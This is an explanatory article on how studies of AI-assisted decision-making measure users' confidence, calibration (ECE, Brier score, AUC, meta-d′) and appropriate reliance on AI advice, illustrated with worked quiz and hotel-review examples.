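# Users' Confidence After Reconsidering AI Advice, and Calibration in AI-Assisted Decisions

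## What people report when they decide with AI advice

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends an answer and a person makes the decision. For example, radiologists read mammograms with software that grades how suspicious each image looks, and people ask chatbots for advice about health or money. The person can accept the advice, reject it, or move part of the way towards it. Researchers usually record both the decision and the person's confidence, which is how sure they say they are that a particular answer is right. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If people are well calibrated, about 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are right.

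Advice can improve people's answers and still leave them overconfident. To test for this, experimenters need confidence ratings from both before and after the advice.

### One trial, step by step

Most laboratory work on the subject uses a design called the judge-advisor system, in which a "judge" answers a question, sees an advisor's opinion, and answers again. Later papers commonly cite Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995) for this design. The early advisors were people, but now the advisor is often an AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice at the right times. Twenty of them used this sequence, and four used a concurrent format, which presents the advice with the question (a few used both).

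Take an invented quiz question: which city lies further north, Rome or New York? A participant picks New York. That is her initial answer. She rates her confidence at 65%, where 50% would mean a coin flip, since there are only two options. The AI then recommends Rome. She thinks about it, switches to Rome as her final answer, and gives a second rating of 75%. (Rome is right, by a little over one degree of latitude.)

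Her first rating of 65 and her second of 75 concern different answers. If she is 75% sure of Rome, she is only 25% sure of New York, so her belief in her initial answer fell by 40 points. An experimenter who subtracts the first rating from the second will record a ten-point gain in confidence, while one who tracks belief in the same city will record a large change of mind. Both measures are legitimate, so readers need to know which one a paper reports.

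Some experiments avoid the problem by recording the answer and the confidence in it on a single scale. In Pescetelli and Yeung's *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which held more. They answered by clicking on a scale from "100% sure left" to "100% sure right", with a gap in the middle so they had to pick a side. They then heard advice from a recorded voice and clicked again, with their first click still on the screen as a shaded mark.

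Other studies ask for the decision and the confidence rating separately. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), participants made predictions, such as whether a person in a census profile earned more than $50,000, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then read the AI's prediction with a short explanation, picked out the features it had highlighted (a check that they had read it), and decided and rated their confidence again. Such ratings can show whether confidence rose or fell, but a 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular share of correct answers, so it is harder to compare with accuracy than a percentage is.

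Advice can be a conversation rather than a single word. In Jones, Wong and colleagues' *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people answered 30 reasoning questions, each with a rating from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, in most conditions a chatbot, for up to five minutes each before updating their answers.

In all these versions, the person commits to an answer before the advice appears, which limits what the results can show. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents graded mammograms on a standard five-category scale and rated their confidence. Four weeks later, they graded the same images with the AI's output and their own earlier grade and confidence rating in view. The paper therefore describes the result as reassessment in an "anchored"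 setting, which may differ from what a reader would conclude on first seeing the image and the AI's opinion together. The same caution applies, to some degree, to anyone who has chosen an answer before seeing the advice.

### Confidence in what, and when

The participant's 65% refers to one answer. Pescetelli and Yeung use the formal definition of this kind of confidence, which is the probability that a decision is correct, given the evidence and the choice made. The same literature commonly uses the word in at least two other senses, and confidence in those senses can rise or fall independently of the first.

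Confidence in one's general ability is different from confidence in a particular answer. Someone may think she is good at geography and still be guessing on a question about Rome. *Probing the Hypersalience Hypothesis*, an experiment in which people estimated strangers' ages from photographs with the help of other people's estimates, measured the two separately. Participants rated their general competence at such judgments before the task, and their confidence in the particular estimate at the end of each trial.

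People can also report how confident they are in the AI. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had people plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat, and asked them to rate their confidence in themselves and in the AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The question about themselves was "How confident are you in planning this event?" A parallel question asked how confident they were in the information that a generative AI system would supply.

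Colombatto and colleagues asked each question twice, before and after the task, and call the two ratings prospective and retrospective confidence. A prospective rating is a forecast, made before there is an answer to be confident in. Both of the quiz participant's ratings are retrospective in this sense, including the one she gives before seeing the advice, because she has already answered.

Someone who felt at ease throughout but produced a poor plan could still give a high rating when asked, "How confident were you in planning this event?" Participants who had not used the AI were told to imagine that they had, and then rated their retrospective confidence in it. Neither rating measures whether people believe a given answer is correct, and a rise in either is weak evidence about how they would rate a diagnosis or a quiz answer.

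### Trust and reliance

Confidence in the AI overlaps with trust, which researchers treat as an attitude of expecting a system to help when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is a behaviour, in which the AI's advice determines a person's final answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that trust and reliance do not always match, since people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, and may trust a system highly only because it tends to agree with them.

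In the quiz, the participant's reliance on the AI is visible because she switched from New York to the AI's answer, Rome. Had she started with Rome, her final answer would have matched the advice even if she had ignored it. For this reason, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measured how often people switched using only problems where their initial decision disagreed with the AI's. Participants rated their trust at the end of each problem, and the analysis related that rating to their behaviour on the next one, so trust was measured separately from behaviour and before it.

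Pescetelli and Yeung likewise asked people to rate each advisor's reliability and separately measured how far they moved along the scale after hearing that advisor. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of scales for measuring competent use of generative AI, concludes that a high or low trust score cannot by itself establish good judgment, which depends on whether trust changes with evidence of the system's performance and whether the person's action suits the risk. Researchers call reliance appropriate when people follow the AI where that is the better choice and otherwise keep their own answer.

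Final confidence is also separate from reliance. The participant could rely on the AI by switching to Rome but have hardly any confidence in that answer, rating it at 55%. Or she could start with Rome, hear the AI agree, and raise her confidence from 65% to 85% without changing her answer.

### Four events that people call reconsidering

Between the initial and the final answer a person "reconsiders", and papers use the word for quite different events.

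Simply answering the same question twice can change people's answers and confidence ratings, even without new information. According to the self-consistency model, which *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* applies to questionnaire items, people draw a sample of considerations each time they face a question. Their answer may therefore differ between occasions, and they should feel surer of the answer they give more often. Repetition can also raise confidence. In *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, witnesses who had recalled an event repeatedly ended 1.6 points more confident on a 100-point scale, a very small effect.

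An opinion from another source is evidence. If the advisor is usually right and reached its view independently, the person deciding has good reason to be more confident when it agrees with them and less confident when it disagrees. How much more confident depends on whether the person and the advisor tend to make the same mistakes.

An explanation also gives people reasons for the advice that they can examine. Many experiments, including Tsuchiya and Baba's, present the advice and explanation together, which makes it impossible to tell which one changed the rating. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) presented them separately. Participants answered visual pattern puzzles alone, again after seeing the AI's prediction, and once more after seeing its explanation. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues made a related comparison between full conversations and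 a bare statement of the AI's chosen option.

Finally, a person may be given a reconsideration prompt, which is a request to go back over an answer, or over the AI's advice, that adds no new evidence about the case. "Are you sure?" is a minimal example. Fujisaki, Yang and Ueda (2023), in *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom of the inner crowd*, used a much more demanding version. People had to assume that their first estimate was inaccurate, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make another. The students in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* generated alternative diagnoses in a written exercise, and their confidence hardly changed. Neither exercise involved an AI, but an interface could easily include either.

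Explanations and prompts are not always easy to separate in practice. A message such as "check whether the patient's age fits this diagnosis" prompts the user to think again but also hints at where the error is. Because the hint gives the user information about the case, the message's effect can't be attributed to thinking again alone.

### Which comparison supports which claim

Fujisaki and colleagues' experiment also shows that a before-and-after comparison can easily mislead. Their 90 students estimated percentages, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, then made a second estimate, and then gave a final answer with both earlier estimates on the screen. For the second estimate, one group was told to assume the first was wrong, another estimated what people in general would say, and a third just answered again. Confidence rose by about six points out of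 100 in every group, but the final answers were reliably more accurate than the first ones only in the group that had considered other people's views.

Confidence rose about as much in the group given no instruction as in the group told to assume its first estimate was wrong. Without that comparison, the experimenters might well have credited the instruction for the increase. With around 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it gives no reason to think the instruction added anything.

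Likewise, to isolate the effect of AI advice on confidence, a study needs a group that answers twice without advice. Comparing against that group controls for repetition, extra time and a second use of the rating scale. It also controls for regression to the mean. Jones and colleagues chose most of the questions for discussion because participants had been especially confident about them, and extreme ratings tend to move back towards the average on a second measurement, with or without advice.

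In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2021) gave two randomly assigned groups the same advice, described to both as 80% accurate, but labelled it as coming from an AI for one group and from humans for the other. Any difference between the groups must therefore come from the label. Because nobody answered twice without advice, the experiment cannot show how much of the change between the first and second responses would have happened anyway.

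Results also depend on whether participants choose to get advice or are assigned it. In Colombatto and colleagues' first study, participants chose whether to ask for advice, and self-confidence rose more among those who declined. In the second study, the researchers assigned advice at random, and self-confidence rose more among those who received it. People who turn down advice differ from people who ask for it, and only random assignment separates that difference from the effect of the advice.

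A study of a reconsideration prompt needs a comparison group that sees the same advice but gets no prompt. In an invented example, three groups begin with an average confidence of 60% in their answers. The group that answers again without advice ends at 66%, the group that sees the AI's advice ends at 70%, and the group that sees the advice and is then told to think again ends at 67%. The advice raised confidence by only four points, because six of the ten points gained also appeared without it. The prompt lowered confidence by three points, even though the group that received it ended more confident than it began.

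Even this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of extra time. Fujisaki and colleagues' students took roughly 18 seconds to make their second estimates when told to assume an error, and about 8 seconds when given no instruction. If a prompt works, it may work only by slowing people down. Testing this would require a comparison group that waits equally long.

### What confidence leads people to do

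These distinctions matter in practice because people use their sense of being right to decide whether to look again, ask someone, or go ahead. A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis, for example, orders another test instead of starting treatment.

The link between confidence and asking for help is well supported. Colombatto and colleagues' participants requested the AI's advice for 81% of the events they planned, and were less likely to request it when they were more confident in their own planning. In a perceptual task, Pescetelli and co-authors found that reported confidence guided people's search for new information. Confidence also affects how people respond to advice. In an exploratory analysis of 206 trials from the puzzle experiment with separate stages, all trials on which the person and the AI disagreed, higher initial confidence went with lower odds of adopting the AI's answer (an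 odds ratio of 0.58, where 1 would mean no association). This held after the researchers accounted for whether the person and the AI were right. Similarly, Vodrahalli and colleagues found across four tasks that people were less likely to change their first response the more extreme it was.

People are often no less sure, or only slightly less sure, when they are wrong, which makes all of this less useful. In an exploratory analysis in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, medical residents' average confidence was almost unrelated to their average accuracy. They wanted to consult a further resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant.

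## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

The medical residents could not rely on their doubts to identify which diagnoses needed checking. A separate problem is confidence that is too high or too low overall. Someone who rates her confidence at 65% for every answer and is right 65% of the time has the right overall level of confidence, but she cannot use those ratings to decide which answers to check.

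Researchers measure calibration separately from discrimination, which is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, list "metacognitive sensitivity", "metacognitive accuracy" and even "reliability" as terms for discrimination, so the formula in a paper is a better guide to what it measures than the label.

### Twenty answers

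Suppose a woman answers twenty quiz questions with four options each and says how sure she is of each answer. She is 60% confident in ten of her answers, and six of them are right. She is 90% confident in the other ten, and seven are right.

Her average overconfidence is her mean confidence minus her accuracy, which is 75% minus 65%, or 10 percentage points. A negative result would mean underconfidence. The figure is easy to compute, but overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others.

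Expected calibration error avoids the cancelling. The researcher groups the answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group regardless of its direction, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total number of answers. The woman's 60% answers have no gap and her 90% answers have a gap of 0.20, so her error is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.10.

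Some studies ask for only one estimate, such as how many questions the person thinks she got right on the whole test. The review *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* accepts this as a way to assess calibration, alongside ratings of each answer. A single estimate measures only average overconfidence. Fleming and Lau point out that a single rating cannot distinguish a reluctance to give oneself low marks from a real inability to notice one's errors.

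### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. For each answer, the researcher takes the confidence f, written as a number between 0 and 1, subtracts the outcome c (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), and squares the result. The score is the average:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − cᵢ)²

A lower score is better. A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The woman's twenty answers add up to 4.90, which gives a score of 0.245, slightly better than the 0.25 she would have scored by writing 50% next to every answer.

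To see why the score is so poor, one can split it into three parts, which Fleming and Lau set out as follows:

Brier score = O + C − R

- O = c̄(1 − c̄), where c̄ is the overall share of right answers. It reflects only how well the person did on the task. Here it is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275.
- C = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − c̄ₖ)² is the calibration part. It compares the confidence in each group with the accuracy in that group, c̄ₖ. Here it is ½ × 0.20² = 0.02.
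- R = (1/N) Σ nₖ(c̄ₖ − c̄)² is resolution, or how far accuracy differs between the groups. Here it is 0.0025, because her 90% answers were right only slightly more often than her 60% answers.

Her Brier score is 0.2275 + 0.02 − 0.0025 = 0.245. Most of it comes from getting seven questions wrong, and very little from her confidence ratings. Two people with the same Brier score may therefore have quite different problems.

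### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Resolution is one measure of discrimination. A more common one is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic". As Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, explain, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half:

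AUC = P(f_right > f_wrong) + ½ P(f_right = f_wrong)

An AUC of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. The woman has 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones, and pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 91 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 28 pairs, and the ratings tie in 45. Each tie counts as half, so her AUC is (28 + 22.5) / 91, or about 0.555, only slightly better than chance.

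To draw the curve, the researcher chooses a cut-off and treats every rating at or above it as "high confidence". With the cut-off at 90%, she has high confidence in 54% of her right answers and 43% of her wrong ones. The researcher plots the first share against the second, repeats this for each possible cut-off and joins the points. The area under the line is the same 0.555.

Many papers use the correlation between confidence and correctness instead. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), a study of whether people remember which of their ideas came from an AI, reports such correlations under the name "metacognitive calibration". For ideas, they were about 0.23 when people had worked either entirely with the AI or entirely without it. These correlations are evidence of modest discrimination, but they don't measure overconfidence, since they would be the same if every participant had added ten points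 to every rating. According to Fleming and Lau, a person's general tendency to give high ratings can also distort correlations, so they prefer the AUC.

### What meta-d′ adds

Discrimination is harder when the task is harder. Someone who guesses every answer will get a few right by luck, but she can't know which ones. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on existing data from visual tasks. The AUC rose as the task became easier, with an average difference of more than two standard deviations between the hardest and easiest conditions. A higher AUC may therefore mean only that someone had an easier task.

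Meta-d′ is an attempt to separate people's insight into their own decisions from their skill at the task. D′ measures how well a person tells two alternatives apart, as a ratio of signal to noise. Meta-d′ is the d′ that a person with ideal insight into her own decisions would have needed to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives a measure of efficiency. Ideal insight would give a ratio of 1. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence behind the decisions is lost when the person rates her confidence. A weak performer who knows when she is guessing can score as well on this ratio as an expert.

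Rahnev still recommends the ratio as a default, though it slightly overcorrects for difficulty and becomes unstable when accuracy falls below about 69%. Like most of the measures in that comparison, it works only for tasks with two options, so it cannot be used for the four-option quiz.

### Lowering every rating by ten points

Suppose the woman reconsiders, keeps all her answers and lowers every rating by ten points. Her mean confidence is now 65%, the same as her accuracy, so her average overconfidence is zero. Her expected calibration error is still 0.10, because the answers she had rated 60% are now ten points underconfident and those she had rated 90% are still overconfident, now by ten points. Her AUC is also unchanged because her ratings are in the same order.

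The Brier score does improve a little, from 0.245 to 0.235, because squaring penalizes one gap of 20 points more than two gaps of ten. Some statisticians, including Chatterjee and Barber (2026) in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, also square the gaps in expected calibration error, which would halve her error from 0.02 to 0.01. But if she took off another ten points, both figures would return to their original values.

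Other changes to the same twenty ratings have very different effects:

| Change to the ratings | Mean confidence | Average overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 10 points | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| All ratings fall by 10 points | 65% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.235 | 0.555 |
| Only the 90% ratings fall, to 70% | 65% | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |
| Every rating becomes 65% | 65% | 0 | 0 | 0.228 | 0.5 |
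| Only the three wrong answers at 90% fall, to 60% | 70.5% | 5.5 points | 0.125 | 0.178 | 0.769 |

A fall in confidence after reconsideration is therefore not by itself an improvement. If an experiment reports only that mean confidence dropped from 75% to 65%, readers can't tell whether the result matches the second, third or fourth row, and in the fourth the woman has lost what little ability she had to tell which answers were right.

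In the last row, confidence falls the least and discrimination improves by far the most, but expected calibration error gets worse. All seven answers she still rates at 90% are right, so she is underconfident about them, and she is overconfident about the answers she rates at 60%, fewer than half of which are right. A researcher who looked only at calibration error would conclude that reconsidering had hurt her, even though she can now tell much better which answers to check.

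Miscalibration of that kind is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that developers can often rescale an AI system's scores, whereas improving its discrimination usually requires changing the model. The woman's ratings can be rescaled in the same way. Anyone who knew her record could read her 90% as near certainty and her 60% as slightly worse than a coin flip.

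### Ratings that are not probabilities

These calculations require confidence ratings in percentages. Some experiments use seven-point scales instead. Converting a 5 out of 7 to 71% doesn't solve this, because the participant never claimed to be right 71% of the time.

Researchers can still compute the AUC, because it needs only the order of the ratings. It shows whether people were surer when they were right, but not whether they were overconfident. This limit applies to the event-planning experiments, in which Colombatto and colleagues assessed "metacognitive calibration" by relating seven-point confidence ratings to how complete each plan was. A slope fitted to such data can show that surer planners tended to write fuller plans, but not that anybody was too sure. Each person wrote only four plans, which is too few to tell whether one person's confidence followed the quality of her work.

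Even confidence stated as a percentage may not match what a person believes. Steyvers and Peters note that appearing overconfident or underconfident can be the best strategy under some reward schemes, for example when confident errors are penalized especially heavily.

### Too few answers

Short tests are a problem for every measure. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised fractions, most of them with a chatbot available, and then took a six-question test without it, rating their confidence in each answer. The researchers tested whether feedback on how people used the chatbot affected their discrimination. But 303 participants got all six questions right or all six wrong. Their AUC can't be calculated, because they have no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare.

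Among the remaining participants, the average AUC was between 0.70 and 0.76 in each of the five groups, with no reliable difference between them. This is weak evidence that the feedback made no difference, because it leaves out 43% of the sample and the AUC is a very coarse score for everyone else. For example, a person with five right answers and one wrong one has only five pairs of right and wrong answers to compare.

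Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person, and ideally 400 for research on differences between individuals. With 50 trials, scores from the odd-numbered and even-numbered trials correlated at only 0.42 on average across the 17 measures, compared with 0.86 with 100 trials. Scores were much less stable from one day to the next. Even with 400 trials, the day-to-day stability of the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was only 0.42.

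Few experiments with AI advice give each participant enough problems to show whether that person is well or badly calibrated, because discussing 100 problems with a chatbot would take more than an afternoon. They can still compare group averages, where errors in individual scores partly cancel. Another approach is to estimate meta-d′ for everyone in a single statistical model, as *HMeta-d* does, which uses data from the whole group to make each person's estimate less noisy.

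Expected calibration error also rises with both good and bad luck. A perfectly calibrated person who gives ten answers at 60% confidence and ten at 90% will rarely get exactly six of the first ten and nine of the second ten right, and any difference counts as error. Such a person's expected calibration error will average about 0.095 through luck alone. The woman in the example scored 0.10, so her twenty answers don't prove that she is miscalibrated.

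Experiments can also have too few answers per person to measure calibration precisely. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year, in three stages of 40 questions each. They computed each person's calibration error from four groups of ratings, with an average of ten answers per group. Luck inflates all of these error values, so comparisons between people or stages are safer than the raw values.

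### Where to draw the bins

Li and colleagues needed to group the confidence ratings because their participants used a slider that ran from 51% to 100%, and few people would choose exactly 73% more than once or twice. Researchers call these groups bins, and the number of bins can change the result.

Errors also cancel when bins are too wide. After the woman lowers all her ratings, she has ten answers at 50% and ten at 80%. If all twenty go in one bin, her mean confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so her measured calibration error is zero. Chatterjee and Barber cite a similar case in which the binned measure is zero for a miscalibrated forecaster.

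When bins are narrow, each holds so few answers that its measured accuracy depends largely on chance. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins grows with sample size. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compared image classifiers after a standard correction of their confidence scores, and the more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

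More data cannot fully solve this. Chatterjee and Barber show that when ratings can take any value in a range, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of calibration error without assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence, however large the sample. Their alternative does away with bins. They sort the answers by confidence, subtract the confidence from the outcome for each one, multiply each difference by that of its neighbour, and average the products:

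rankECE = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − fᵢ)(cᵢ₊₁ − fᵢ₊₁)

If a person is overconfident in part of the scale, neighbouring differences there will tend to be negative, so their products will tend to be positive. If she is well calibrated, the products will average out to about zero. The method came closer than binning to the true squared error in a range of tests, but those tests used simulated data and software that classifies product reviews, not people's confidence ratings. Calibration is easier to measure for people who answer in round numbers, because each number can be its own bin, though they still need to give enough answers at each number.

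### Pooling people

Combining everyone's answers in the same bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose two people answer the same questions and rate every answer at 80%, and one is right 60% of the time while the other is always right. Their combined accuracy is 80%, so together they look perfectly calibrated, even though the first is overconfident and the second is underconfident.

Pooling can also show discrimination that no individual has. Suppose a strong student gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets nine right, while a weak student gives ten at 60% and gets six right. Each student is equally confident in right and wrong answers, so each has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC of the twenty answers together is 0.70, because the stronger student is also more confident. A researcher who wants to know whether people can spot their own errors has to compute the AUC for each person first, which brings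 back the problem of too few answers.

Correlations across people have the same limitation. Before Li and colleagues' participants saw any AI advice, those with higher average confidence were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17). In the two later stages, the correlation was close to zero, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign of poorer calibration overall. But the correlation shows only whether more confident people were more accurate. It would still be 0.17 if everyone's confidence were 20 points higher.

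### When advice changes accuracy too

In Li and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's, while the accuracy of those answers stayed about the same. The effect on calibration therefore depended on how confident each person was to begin with. Calibration got worse for overconfident people whose confidence rose towards the AI's, and better for those who had started out more confident than the AI.

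Good advice, however, should make final answers more accurate. Suppose the woman in the example sees the AI's advice, and her accuracy rises from 65% to 80% while her mean confidence rises from 75% to 85%. Her overconfidence falls from 10 percentage points to 5, even though she is more confident. Overconfidence can also grow when accuracy improves, if confidence rises more than accuracy does. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people using a language model did about three points better on law-school reasoning problems and overestimated their scores by about four. To tell whether the AI made them more overconfident, we also need to know how much people who worked alone overestimated their scores.

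Accuracy also affects the other measures. The first part of the Brier score, O, falls from 0.2275 to 0.16 when accuracy rises from 65% to 80%, so the score can improve by almost 0.07 with no change in calibration or resolution. The AUC is likely to rise simply because advice has made the questions easier.

Meta-d′ does not solve this problem. *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback* notes that its ratio to d′ can exceed 1 if people use additional information after making their choice. AI advice is such information, so if a researcher pairs the initial answer with a confidence rating given after the advice, a person may appear remarkably good at judging her own decisions when she has only learned that the AI disagreed with her.

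## Measuring whether people rely on AI at the right times

Confidence ratings show how sure people are of their answers, but not whether they followed the AI when they should have. To find that out, researchers compare each person's initial answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer with the correct answer. Researchers can score the results in several ways, and the same person can do well on one score and badly on another.

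### One hundred hotel reviews

Suppose a man decides whether each of 100 hotel reviews is genuine or fake. He answers alone, sees the AI's verdict, and answers again. He and the AI are both right about 50 of the reviews at first and both wrong about 10. Only the AI is right about 30, and only the man is right about 10. His first answers are therefore 60% correct, and the AI's are 80% correct.

Since there are only two possible answers, he and the AI disagree on the 40 reviews that only one of them gets right. Suppose he changes his answer only when they disagree. He switches to the AI's answer on 21 of the 30 reviews that only the AI gets right, and keeps his own answer on 4 of the 10 that only he gets right. With the 50 reviews they both get right, his final accuracy is 75% (50 + 21 + 4 out of 100).

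Each review of AI advice falls into one of eight cases, which researchers label in different ways. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies. Ten use what they call the traditional view, which considers only whether the advice and the final answer are right. Another ten use a scheme that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues introduced in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), which also considers the initial answer.

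| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | Reviews | Traditional label | Schemmer and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 21 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
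| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, since reliance is not visible there. They also leave out cases where both are wrong at first but the person ends up right, since the final answer came from neither the person's first attempt nor the AI's advice. The second exclusion can leave out real successes. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had experienced trivia players compete in teams with AI systems. When neither the humans nor the AI had the right answer at first, the teams still found it 5.5% of the time.

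### How often people follow the advice

The simplest measures don't depend on whether the person or the AI is right. The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the advice. The man's is 87%, but it would have been 60% if he had never seen the advice. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which he adopts the AI's answer. His is 27 of 40, or 67.5%, but he could have the same rate if he chose at random when to switch.

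When the answers are numbers, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (AI's estimate − initial estimate)

If a woman guesses that a stranger is 40, the AI estimates 50, and she settles on 46, the weight is 6/10, or 0.6. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review has this fraction upside down.) The weight can't be calculated if the AI's estimate is the same as her first guess. It also doesn't show whether she moved the right distance, since 46 is too far if the stranger is 44 and not far enough if he is 50.

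Some studies instead ask people about their reliance on AI. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a dashboard with a chat assistant for industrial tasks, asked participants how willing they were to rely on each system for later decisions. Such answers are only a rough guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

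### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The measured rate of over-reliance depends on which cases researchers count. On the traditional view, the man over-relied on 16 of the 20 reviews where the AI was wrong, or 80%. Schemmer and colleagues would count only the 10 of those 20 that he had right at first. He gave up his correct answer on 6 of them, or 60%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same 6 by all 40 disagreements, which gives 15%. The corresponding rates for his under-reliance are 11%, 30% and 22.5%. Readers can't compare rates from two papers without checking which denominator each uses.

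The difference between 80% and 60% comes from the 10 reviews that the man and the AI both got wrong. Schemmer and colleagues argue that it matters ethically whether an AI talked someone out of a right answer or merely failed to correct a wrong one. Their two measures keep these apart:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Here it is 21/30 = 0.70.
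- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps the initial answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Here it is 4/10 = 0.40.

A perfect user would score 1 on both measures, but Schemmer and colleagues expect nobody to do so in practice, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could spot.

Comparing the two rates shows whether someone can tell good advice from bad. The man adopted the AI's answer in 70% of the disagreements where it was right and 60% of those where it was wrong, so he could barely tell them apart. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the first rate by the second to get an "appropriate reliance ratio". The man's ratio is 1.17, where 1 means that people follow right and wrong advice equally often.

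In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues analysed data from 199 people who each judged 16 hotel reviews, chosen so that the AI was right about half of them. Without explanations, people switched to the AI's answer about 30% of the time when it was right (a relative AI reliance of 0.30) and 28% of the time when it was wrong (a relative self-reliance of 0.72). Schemmer and colleagues took the 0.72 as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two switching rates are nearly equal, so people were mostly just reluctant to switch. When the interface highlighted the words that had influenced the AI, the rates were 39% and 31%. The wider gap is a better result, although the increase in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

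### When people become firmer

Suppose a reconsideration prompt makes the man more likely to keep his initial answers. He switches to the AI's answer on only 15 of the 30 reviews that the AI alone gets right, but he keeps his own answer on 7 of the 10 that he alone gets right.

| Measure | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 67.5% | 45% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.70 | 0.50 |
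| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Over-reliance (of 10 cases) | 60% | 30% |
| Under-reliance (of 30 cases) | 30% | 50% |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.67 |
| Final accuracy | 75% | 72% |

The user's over-reliance has halved, and he is better at telling good advice from bad, but he has become less accurate. Because of the prompt, he kept three right answers that he would have given up, but missed six that he would have gained by switching. When he and the AI disagree, the AI is right three times as often as he is, so a general reluctance to switch loses him more right answers than it preserves.

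This prompt would appear successful in a study that measured only over-reliance. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 studies measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance.

Schemmer and colleagues also give a condition for when a person with advice does better than the AI alone. The right answers that the person rescues from wrong advice must outnumber the pieces of right advice that the person rejects:

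relative self-reliance × 10 > (1 − relative AI reliance) × 30

Here 10 is the number of reviews that only the man got right, and 30 is the number that only the AI got right. Without the prompt, he keeps his own correct answer on 4 of the 10 and rejects the AI's correct advice on 9 of the 30, so his accuracy is five points below the AI's 80%. With the prompt, those counts rise to 7 and 15. If his relative self-reliance stayed at 0.40, he would need a relative AI reliance above 0.87 to beat the AI.

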